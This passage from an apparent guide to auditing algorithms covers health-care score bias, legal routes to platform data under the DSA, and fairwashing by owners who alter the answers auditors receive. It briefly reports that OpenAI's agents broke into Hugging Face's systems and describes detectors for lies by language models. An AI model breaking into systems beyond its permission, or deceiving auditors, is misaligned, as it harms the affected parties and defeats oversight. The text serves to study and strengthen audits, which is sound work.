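When the researchers contacted the maker, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Together they tried a new target that combined health with cost. Under the old target, Black patients in the maker's data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients at a given score. The new target reduced that gap by 84%, to 7,758. The new target was an experiment, and the maker planned to change the product in a later round of development.

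Regulators reacted on the day *Science* published the study. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, two New York agencies told UnitedHealth to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the letter in which the agencies called the results unlawful, "whether intentional or not". The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested its own risk models using the study's definition of bias.

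Some of the researchers went on to work with dozens of health organisations. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) reports that algorithms predicting the wrong target were far more common than algorithms predicting the right target badly for some groups. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) notes that US federal requirements have been narrowing. Runquist turns instead to the health systems that buy such tools, and provides an equity checklist for them to use before purchase.

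### Can an audit question a system's purpose?

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use the same case to argue that most audits start too late. By the time the auditor compares error rates, an institution has already decided what to predict. A punitive welfare policy can make mistakes equally often in every group, and a good audit result then gives the policy an authority it has not earned. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering", though they don't accuse auditors of doing it deliberately. They want every consequential audit to answer four more questions:

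- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider, including not automating at all?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract, and could the institution change supplier?
- Who benefits and who bears the errors, including the delays and appeals that a system may shift onto applicants?
- Who can contest a decision, reach a responsible person and get a timely remedy?

The health-care case supports only part of this argument, because an audit did expose the wrong objective. The algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, so the researchers could test the score against that goal. The playbook turns this into a procedure. The auditor writes down what the algorithm should predict given the decision it informs (the ideal target) and the variable it does predict (the actual target), then tests the score against the ideal target. Routine accuracy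 checks won't reveal a mismatch between the two, so a person has to define the ideal target first.

An audit can cover some of the other questions too. Eticas's guide counts failure to consider options without technology as a form of bias, so an auditor can ask the owner for evidence that it considered them. Interviews and records can show how long appeals take and how many succeed. The playbook tells organisations to suspend or abandon an algorithm that they can't repair, so an auditor can recommend more than adjustments.

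Measurement cannot establish whether a purpose is legitimate. The care programme aimed partly to reduce costs, and Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting costs a reasonable choice for that reason. If saving money had been its only declared aim, the same figures would have been evidence against the policy more than against the algorithm. An audit can show who loses under such a policy. Whether that loss is acceptable is a political decision unless a law already forbids it, and the people affected should have a say.

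Outside auditors seldom see the contracts and internal documents that would show who chose the system's objective. They can at least state which objective they took as given, so that readers don't mistake a low error rate for approval of that objective.

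## Getting access: legal routes, agreements and risks

An auditor with a testable question still needs evidence, most of which belongs to an organisation that may not want an audit. The table lists the main ways to get that evidence, starting with those that need the least cooperation from the organisation.

| Route | Who can use it | What it yields | Time | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
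| Public pages and interfaces | Anyone | What ordinary users see | Immediate | The owner blocks the auditor or closes the interface |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Anyone, in many countries | Public bodies' documents, sometimes data or models | 20 working days by law for UK bodies and US federal agencies; appeals can take years | The agency never had the documents, or the supplier claims trade secrecy |
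| Personal data requests | The person whom the data describe | That person's records, and an explanation of automated decisions | One month in the EU, or three for complex requests | Answers are incomplete, and one record shows no pattern |
| Court orders | A party to a lawsuit | Whatever the court orders, including code | Weeks for an urgent order, years for a full case | The parties settle, or the evidence stays confidential |
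| EU right to public platform data | Researchers with no commercial interest in the result | Public posts in bulk | "Without undue delay" by law, though X repeatedly took over a month to reply | The platform refuses, or supplies incomplete data |
| EU right to non-public platform data | Researchers at research organisations | Internal logs and records | About 80 working days for the regulator's decision, then the platform's response | The regulator finds the application inadequate |
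| Negotiated agreement | Whoever the owner accepts | Whatever the owner offers | Depends on the negotiation | The owner limits the questions or controls publication |

### Public pages, requests and lawsuits

Platforms used to offer researchers free application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program request data in bulk. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). Researchers who scrape a platform's pages instead usually break its terms of service. In the United States this is mainly a matter of contract. Sandvig and other researchers challenged the federal computer-crime law that had worried him in 2014, and in 2020 a court in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under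 that law. The company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's account.

Freedom-of-information laws cover public bodies, so they suit audits of welfare, policing and schools. Lighthouse Reports used them to get the model that scored Rotterdam's welfare recipients for fraud risk. The laws mostly don't cover private companies, and an agency that bought its system may hold little more than a contract and marketing material. It makes sense to request the contract, tender documents, any test results and the model separately, so that a dispute over one doesn't delay the rest.

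Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer in Austria whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court said she had a right to an explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not count as one. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information. An auditor looking for a disparity needs many people to send requests and pool the answers, as some ride-hailing drivers have done. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse abusive requests that people make for purposes other than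 protecting their data, which could include requests made for an audit.

A lawsuit can give outsiders access to material they could not get by asking. The facial recognition case in Buenos Aires is one example. Another is the suit Houston teachers brought in 2014 over software that rated them by their pupils' test results. The lawsuit gave their expert far more access to the code than any individual teacher had, but the expert still could not reproduce the scores. In 2017 the judge let the teachers' due-process claim go forward. The school district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. Few auditors can plan on this route, because it needs a claimant with a legal grievance and the money to pursue it.

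### The EU's right to non-public data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers rights to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rights cover both public data and data that outsiders cannot see. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives logs of what users were exposed to and records of moderation as examples of the second kind. Both rights are limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, a category that includes illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or minors. Most hiring tools and welfare scores are therefore out of reach, but ChatGPT is covered because the Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026. It has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under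 EU's Digital Services Act*.

For non-public data, the gatekeeper is a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that each EU country appoints under the law. A delegated act, meaning detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025, fills in the procedure. It took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). The steps are as follows:

1. The researcher first considers whether public data would be enough. If not, they apply through an EU portal, with a separate application for each platform.
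2. The application can go to the coordinator in the researcher's own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. For most large platforms that is Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A home coordinator only gives an opinion, and the platform's coordinator decides.
3. The deciding coordinator checks seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding and be able to keep the data secure. The request must be no larger than the research needs, and the research must help people understand systemic risks or the platform's measures against them. The researcher must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
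4. If the application passes, the coordinator grants "vetted researcher" status and sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must then propose an alternative.
5. The platform provides the data through an API or a secure computing environment. According to HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page by the Croatian regulator, it also has to document the data, including a log of changes. The coordinator can still end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

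A "research organisation" here is a university, institute or similar body whose main aim is to do scientific research on a not-for-profit basis. Most newsrooms and campaign groups would not meet this definition. Researchers do not have to be based in the EU.

This route produced very little in its first year. A Commission official said in May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and that none had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). The day before Brandstätter's report, the Commission and several coordinators had met the platforms to prepare for the first requests. There were still no approvals in mid-September, according to notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

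The conditions are demanding. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were refused on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven conditions, although its data-security plan followed the standards of research grants that the team had won. They could not prove that they were university researchers because they had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept. The regulator also wanted more information on their independence, data security, choice of data and time frames, and publication plans.

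Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves more than the regulator. They conclude that they treated a legal procedure, whose outcome could later be challenged in court, as a grant application. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is sound advice for a large university, but it means small teams will struggle to use the right at all. Audits with a deadline, such as an election, can hardly depend on it.

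### The right to public data, and the fine on X

The right to public data, in Article 40(12), has applied since 2023 and has fewer conditions. Under European Commission (2025) guidance, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and make a proportionate request. They don't have to belong to an institution, so non-profits can apply. The platform itself judges the application, which is a weakness.

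In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million over researchers' access to data. It was the first penalty under the Digital Services Act. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision, which a US congressional committee had published. For the first five months X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024, the only month for which the published version gives a figure. Three employees handled the requests part-time. X rejected researchers for being outside the EU or for studying how people used the platform rather than how it was built. The Commission found both grounds invalid. It also found that X could not forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data or require them to ask permission first.

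X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026. It argues, among other things, that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that the article does not contain, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026). Meanwhile, X submitted a plan to comply, which the Commission accepted in July. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says that X will provide free access, screen applications faster and change its terms so that they no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. X has six months to do this and must then submit an external audit of the changes. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan even though the board of national coordinators had judged it insufficient, mainly because of its provisions for that audit.

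Researchers have also sued X themselves. In February 2025 Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, and the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which brings strategic lawsuits, asked the Berlin Regional Court for access to data on the German election. Euronews (2025) reported that the court ordered X to provide it within 72 hours of the filing. The court lifted the order after an oral hearing, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for the two organisations, explain in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that DRI had waited too long. German courts doubt that a matter is urgent if the applicant lets more than a month or two pass.

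For its study of the 2026 Hungarian election, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused access. A different judge in the same court decided that the case did not belong in Germany, which would have left DRI to sue in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. On 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court reversed that decision and ordered X to give DRI access through its API, without quotas, until 30 June. The court read Article 40(12) as giving researchers, including organisations, a right that they can enforce where they are based. Other German courts need not follow the ruling, and Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that EU case law has not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act.

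Researchers who get access may still receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report a test of the research tools that Meta and TikTok provide. During the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, the researchers used controlled accounts to record every post those accounts were shown on Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed, then requested the same posts through the official tools. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and the rate for political posts was about twice as high. TikTok's tool also left out 154 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser, including many of the labels that reveal moderation.

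These losses matter for an audit because they are not random. A study of harmful posts that uses only the official tool will miss many of the posts that moderators later removed. In October 2025, the Commission had already preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok failed to give researchers adequate access. TikTok told TechInformed that it had admitted almost 1,000 research teams. Although this addresses complaints about refusals, it doesn't show whether those teams can get complete data.

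### Retaliation and the privacy argument

Companies have sometimes acted against researchers who collect data independently. In 2021 Facebook did this to two projects that relied on volunteers. One was New York University's Ad Observatory, whose browser extension copied the political adverts its volunteers saw and information on how they had been targeted. That August Facebook closed the accounts of the project's researchers, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, which also cut off their access to its advert archive and CrowdTangle. Facebook cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Within days an FTC official replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

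The other project was AlgorithmWatch's study of Instagram, for which about 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that recorded their feeds. Early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and the GDPR. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action, which Facebook denied making. It ended the project in July because it could not risk a legal fight with so large a company.

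In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published reports on hate speech on the platform, based partly on scraped posts. X alleged breach of contract and claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

Governments have since added to the pressure. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of promoting censorship, including the Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed. A judge temporarily barred the authorities from detaining Ahmed, who lives in the United States. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the congressional committee that published the X decision also released the names of European disinformation researchers, some connected with DRI. An auditor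 should therefore plan for legal costs and the safety of named staff before collecting data.

The platforms' main justification is privacy, and it has some force. A volunteer's feed contains posts by people who never agreed to take part. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data that an academic's app had harvested about its users' Facebook friends. TikTok argues that looser safeguards would put the Digital Services Act in conflict with the GDPR. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch addressed the privacy concern by deleting data about other users as soon as its server received them. Bekavac and Palmieri have a stronger reply to X, which sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so the data can hardly be too sensitive for researchers who have to meet security conditions. That reply does not extend to private messages or browsing records, for which strict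 vetting is easier to defend.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a commitment, in law or in a company's terms, not to punish research that meets certain conditions. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, asked Facebook to adopt one for public-interest journalism and research, but Facebook did not. The first 2021 draft of the US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act also contained one, but no version of the bill had become law by the end of the 2023–24 Congress. The US Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

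*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, makes a similar proposal for AI models. It asks AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts, with an independent body deciding who qualifies. Auditors need both protections because a company can stop a study by closing an account, without going to court. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the proposal, but it depends on companies adopting it voluntarily.

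The EU has come closest to binding protection through its decision on X, but this covers only eligible researchers who study systemic risks. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has promised only to stop forbidding scraping in its terms, not to permit it, so researchers may still face technical blocks.

### What an access agreement should settle

When the evidence exists only inside the company, the auditor usually has to negotiate. The details of the contract then decide how independent the audit can be, as with HireVue's non-disclosure agreement and the terms on which pymetrics shared its data. Five points matter most:

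- **Veto.** The owner should have no power to stop publication. It can reasonably have a right to comment first.
- **Redaction.** The contract should name what the owner may remove, such as personal data or security details, and the report should mark every cut. A right to remove anything "non-public" is too broad, because nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public.
- **Scope.** An auditor who can answer only agreed questions has to ignore whatever else turns up, so the contract should allow new questions.
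- **Time.** Access should last long enough for the auditor to analyse the evidence and come back with further requests.
- **Publication.** A fixed date keeps the owner from delaying a report until nobody needs it.

Researchers can control what they publish and still depend on the company for data. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics, whom it did not pay, control the text of their papers, but its own employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called this "independence by permission" in a 2023 article in *Science*. He judged the research rigorous but did not recommend the arrangement as a model, partly because the academics relied on Meta to tell them what data existed.

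The outside investigation of OpenAI in 2026 had much tighter terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI let in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators could still establish important facts, but readers can't assume there were no problems beyond those in the report. There was no other external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on frontier AI, which defines reportable incidents narrowly, so outsiders had little leverage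 to demand better terms.

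## Deciding how much access is enough, and checking that the evidence is genuine

Some audits can succeed under restrictions like those METR accepted at OpenAI, but others would fail. Before negotiating, an auditor needs to know what access its question requires and how to check that the evidence it receives is genuine.

### The argument against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, is too little for a rigorous audit. They give several reasons:

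- A chatbot accepts more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures.
- The auditor cannot test the model separately from the filters around it, which makes a fault hard to trace.
- An owner who knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying fault in place.
- When language models explain their own answers, the explanations often don't match how they reached them.

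With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input will make the model fail, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back easily. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. Without white-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't do this, but with it, the auditor can check whether the model's internal numerical values distinguish conservative from liberal users. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on the user's politics, although methods for reading these values are still imperfect.

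Developers object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that the model can stay on the developer's servers while auditors run tests through a controlled interface or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors would add legal protection.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least black-box access, and that whether they need more depends on the context. Querying a system yields concrete evidence about that system and works for any kind of model. They also say the results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the owner gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else.

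### How much data a disparity audit needs

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models. One model predicted which of 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years. The other used 221,702 survey records from New York State to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and kept 30% for the audit. They measured the racial disparity with complete audit data, then degraded the data and checked how far the result moved. They did this under three levels of access:

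| What the auditor receives | A real audit with broadly similar access | Result of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A confusion matrix for each group | Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, on fraud detection in childcare benefits (2021) | Reliable above about 5,000 records, even with strong privacy protection |
| Individual records, with the model's predictions or the ability to query it | ProPublica, on COMPAS (2016) | Reliable with complete data and more than about 1,000 records |
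| Individual records and the model's type and settings, but no predictions | La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, on fraud scores for family benefits (2023) | As reliable for a given audit sample, but needs far more data, because the auditor uses most of it to rebuild the model |

The confusion matrices contained random noise, added through differential privacy so that the statistics would reveal almost nothing about whether any one person's record was in the data. A smaller value of the setting called epsilon means more noise and stronger privacy.

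With more than about 5,000 records, the noisy tables led to the right conclusion even at an epsilon of 0.05, which is very strong privacy protection. With 1,000 records, epsilon had to be about 0.5 or higher. Estimates of the disparity's exact size were less reliable. At 5,000 records and an epsilon of 0.05, only 6% to 45% of them, depending on the case, fell within the range that the complete data gave. Even so, a large agency can hardly cite privacy as a reason to withhold such tables. Their main drawback is that the agency must produce new ones whenever the auditor has a new question, such as whether Black women fare worse than Black men.

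Individual records allow such questions, but small samples can mislead. In one case, the parole model disadvantaged Black people by 7 percentage points. Yet in over 10% of samples of 1,000 records, and in 25% of samples of 500, it appeared to disadvantage white people instead. Such reversals were very unlikely when the model was strongly biased. The simulation also retrained the model on 100 different splits of the data, which adds variation, so an auditor testing one fixed model should see fewer reversals.

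Missing columns caused trouble when the auditor had to run the records through the model. The parole results became unreliable after the researchers removed five to seven of the least important columns, and the insurance results after only two or three. Losing a single important column could hide a large disparity. Outside auditors often don't know which columns the model uses, so they may not notice that one is missing. They can avoid the problem by asking for the model's original predictions along with the records, because they can then calculate the disparity without rerunning the model.

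Gaps in the data also matter if they affect one group more than another. When the researchers deleted 1% of the values in the five most important columns, for the disadvantaged group only, an average of 72% of the estimates stayed within the range obtained from complete data. That share fell to 25% when the auditor had to rebuild the model.

Synthetic data did worst. It consists of invented records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones, and owners may offer it to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues tested four programs that generate it. Data from one, PrivBayes, made the groups look equal whatever the true disparity, and data from the other three understated the disparity. One likely reason is that such programs smooth away unusual records, which more often belong to minorities. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the consultancy Deloitte and the Dutch foundation Algorithm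 Audit have both presented synthetic data as usable for audits. It may still help an auditor prepare. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors develop their tests on a mock dataset and the owner then runs them on the real one.

The simulated auditors had advantages that real ones often lack. They knew everyone's race and the true outcome, and they compared only two groups. Those who had to rebuild the model also knew its exact type and settings. The researchers created the cases of high disparity artificially, by reassigning people's race in the data. The thresholds of 1,000 and 5,000 records are therefore rough minimums for a simple comparison, and an audit of several smaller groups would need more.

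### Which questions need a look inside the model

Goyal and colleagues tested how well extra data or computing power can make up for having less access to a model. They trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that answer yes or no) with fairness gaps of different sizes, measuring each gap as the difference between the average predictions for two groups. They then trained another neural network to act as the auditor and estimate each gap. The auditor could make between 4 and 100 queries. It saw the final prediction alone, the prediction and the raw score behind it, or both of these plus some or all of the classifier's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations.

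More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except when the auditor network was small. A larger auditor network, the experiment's measure of computing power, reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to calculate it. The benefit of computing power partly reflects the design of the experiment, since a human auditor can subtract one average from another without training a neural network.

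The second experiment used 1,500 classifiers and a dishonest owner. For some queries, the owner returned the model's response to a similar input, chosen to give the opposite prediction. The auditor network had to pick out these false responses. Goyal and colleagues scored it on AUROC, a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

An auditor that saw only the final prediction scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, which is well above chance but far too low to accuse a company of cheating over any single answer. An owner could also fake the hidden layers, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a prediction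 from yes to no.

A third experiment tested how well detectors could identify lies by four large language models. Most of the benefit of access came from a single hidden layer, and the detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on.

The classifiers were toy models with five inputs and artificial data. The auditor network also learned from hundreds of models whose true gaps or false answers the researchers already knew, and no outside auditor has such a collection. Goyal and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other audit tasks. Each of the two main findings has a simple explanation, so the general pattern is believable, but the numbers are not a sound basis for setting an access requirement.

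The results support Casper and colleagues on some questions but not others. An auditor can tell whether selection rates differ between groups almost as well from outputs alone, if there are enough of them and they are genuine. Finding out why the rates differ usually requires documents, training data or the model itself. Neither experiment tested for rare and dangerous failures in large models, where the case for white-box access is strongest.

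### How an owner can pass by changing the answers

Fairwashing means giving an auditor evidence that makes a system look fairer than it is. Suppose a lender's model accepts 50 of 100 men and 12 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.24. To reach the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, the lender has to show the auditor 40 accepted women, so it reports 28 of the 88 rejected women as accepted. Real applicants still get the original decisions. If the auditor sends more queries, it only measures the false answers more precisely.

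*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) proves that if an auditor's only source is the answers the owner supplies, and those answers meet the fairness threshold, the auditor cannot tell a manipulated system from a fair one.

A system's owner can hide a small gap between groups by changing very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum number as the amount by which the gap exceeds the permitted limit, multiplied by the size of the smaller group in the test. With 200 people in each group and a gap 0.01 over the limit, the owner has to change only two answers out of 400. Cheating is even easier when the test includes few members of a minority group.

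Godinot and colleagues also describe a real case, reported by Reuters in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching for scams in Meta's public library of the adverts on its platforms. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches itself and deleted the adverts that came up. The deletions removed real scams, but they also made Meta's advertising look cleaner to the regulators than it was overall.

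### How an auditor can check the answers

A system's owner can tailor its answers only if it recognises the auditor. Auditors can therefore disguise their queries by sending them through the interface ordinary customers use, from different network addresses and at a normal pace. Not sending all the queries at once also helps. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) treats a single batch as the worst case for the auditor, because the platform can study the whole test before answering any of the queries. Covert queries don't work for a welfare or sentencing score that has no public interface.

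When an owner provides a special interface for audits, the auditor can compare its answers with those the public gets. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this with a model that predicted whether people had high incomes and had an impact ratio of 0.24. The model passed a test of the audit interface alone once the owner had changed about 32% of the women's rejections. The auditor then checked some answers against the public interface. That interface did not record gender, so the auditor inferred it from first names, with 94.2% accuracy. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for this comparison, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time. Using about 340 queries made detection almost certain but left fewer for measuring the disparity.

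Wrong guesses about gender produce mismatches even when the owner is honest, so the auditor needs to estimate how many to expect. That estimate should come from a census or another outside source. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues warn that an owner who supplies the estimate can overstate it and hide manipulation among the supposed errors.

Auditors can also plant check queries, whose correct answers they already know. Suppose the owner changes *m* of *n* answers and the auditor plants *k* checks. Godinot and colleagues put the chance of catching the owner at

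1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

where *q* is the chance that a check looks like an ordinary query to the owner. If the checks are perfectly disguised, 20 of them among 400 queries have a 64% chance of exposing an owner who changed 20 answers. If the owner changed only two answers, the chance is under 10%. Check queries are therefore good at catching large deceptions and poor at catching an owner who just needs to get under a limit.

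To make small deceptions harder, Godinot and colleagues propose that the owner answer a much larger set of queries in advance. A cryptographic method then lets the auditor read a selection of the answers without the owner learning which ones. An owner who doesn't know the selection has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. The proposal assumes a regulator that can force the owner to take part, so most third-party auditors could use it only if the owner agreed.

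If a system has no public interface, the people affected by its decisions can provide the second source. An auditor can collect their decision letters, find the same cases in the owner's logs and run those cases through the version of the system supplied for the audit. Starting from the letters is best because an owner can leave cases out of a log. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as a later update, so the auditor should ask which version was in use at the time of the decision.

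Such comparisons have exposed gaps in the data that platforms give researchers. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) took viewing histories donated by TikTok users and requested the same videos through the platform's research tool. The tool failed to return many videos that anyone could still watch on the site. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, describe the full method of the test of Instagram and TikTok feeds during elections. Their controlled accounts scrolled for over 200 hours and collected more than 4,000 posts. Matching the TikTok posts was simple because TikTok's research tool accepts the ID number in a video's web address. Meta's tool replaces the platform's identifiers with new ones to protect privacy, which makes the data harder to verify. The researchers had to match those posts through bulk searches and check doubtful cases by hand.

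Missing posts do not prove fairwashing, because they can result from general rules unrelated to any particular audit, such as Meta's minimum follower count.

### Two cases of misleading data from Facebook

Social Science One is a consortium that gives academics access to Facebook data. Its largest dataset recorded how often users viewed, clicked and shared web links. On 10 September 2021 Facebook announced that the American part was seriously incomplete. Facebook had left out everyone without a detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, reports that academics had used the data for two years. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the flaw by comparing the dataset with Facebook's own published figures on popular posts. Facebook apologised, and researchers said they had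 lost months of work.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) had just published a study based on the dataset, and repeated it with corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. Fake news made up 10% of clicks for December 2018 in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data. The error therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate attempt to look good.

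The corrected figure was still far too high for Facebook as a whole. In an independent panel run by the research company Nielsen, fake news made up 2.5% of clicks. The difference came mainly from a documented rule that limited the dataset to links users had shared publicly at least 100 times. People share fake news publicly more often than other links they see, so the rule inflated its share of clicks. When Allen and colleagues applied the same rule to the Nielsen data, they also got 7%. They needed the second source to measure this distortion, because correcting Facebook's mistake could not reveal it.

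The other case is Meta's research with outside academics on the 2020 US election. In one experiment, from 24 September to 23 December 2020, researchers gave randomly chosen Facebook users a feed in reverse chronological order and compared it with the usual algorithmic feed. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithmic feed, which the 2023 article did not report. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these changes may explain a considerable part of the difference. Using the same dataset of web links that Facebook had corrected in 2021, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of the changes.

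Readers cannot simply subtract the 24% from the 40.9%, because Bagchi and colleagues compared two periods rather than two feeds, classified content by the reliability of the news outlet, and used dates that only partly overlapped with the experiment. The original researchers stand by their results, and their article had warned that a different ranking system might produce different ones. Random assignment still makes the experiment's comparison valid for the feed Facebook ran in those three months. The dispute is over whether that feed resembled Facebook's at other times.

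Outsiders can't settle this because Meta has not published a full list of the changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol. The memo covers 12 of the 63 measures. One of them appears to have reduced the reach of posts containing keywords about voter fraud. It ended on 30 November and returned after 6 January. If it did reduce the reach of those posts, the feed changed at least once partway through the experiment.

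These sources contain no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study, but such changes can undermine an audit whatever the motive. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, whereas platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. Auditors can ask in the access agreement for a dated list of changes. They can also repeat a small, fixed set of queries throughout the study, because a sudden shift in the answers may indicate a change that the owner has not disclosed.

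## Testing from outside with constructed inputs and accounts

Auditors who do not want to depend on data from a system's owner can write their own inputs or set up their own accounts and compare how the system responds.

| Design | What the auditor constructs | What the auditor compares | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | Two CVs or prompts that differ in one attribute | Scores or answers within each pair | The pair differs in a second way, or the system's answers vary at random |
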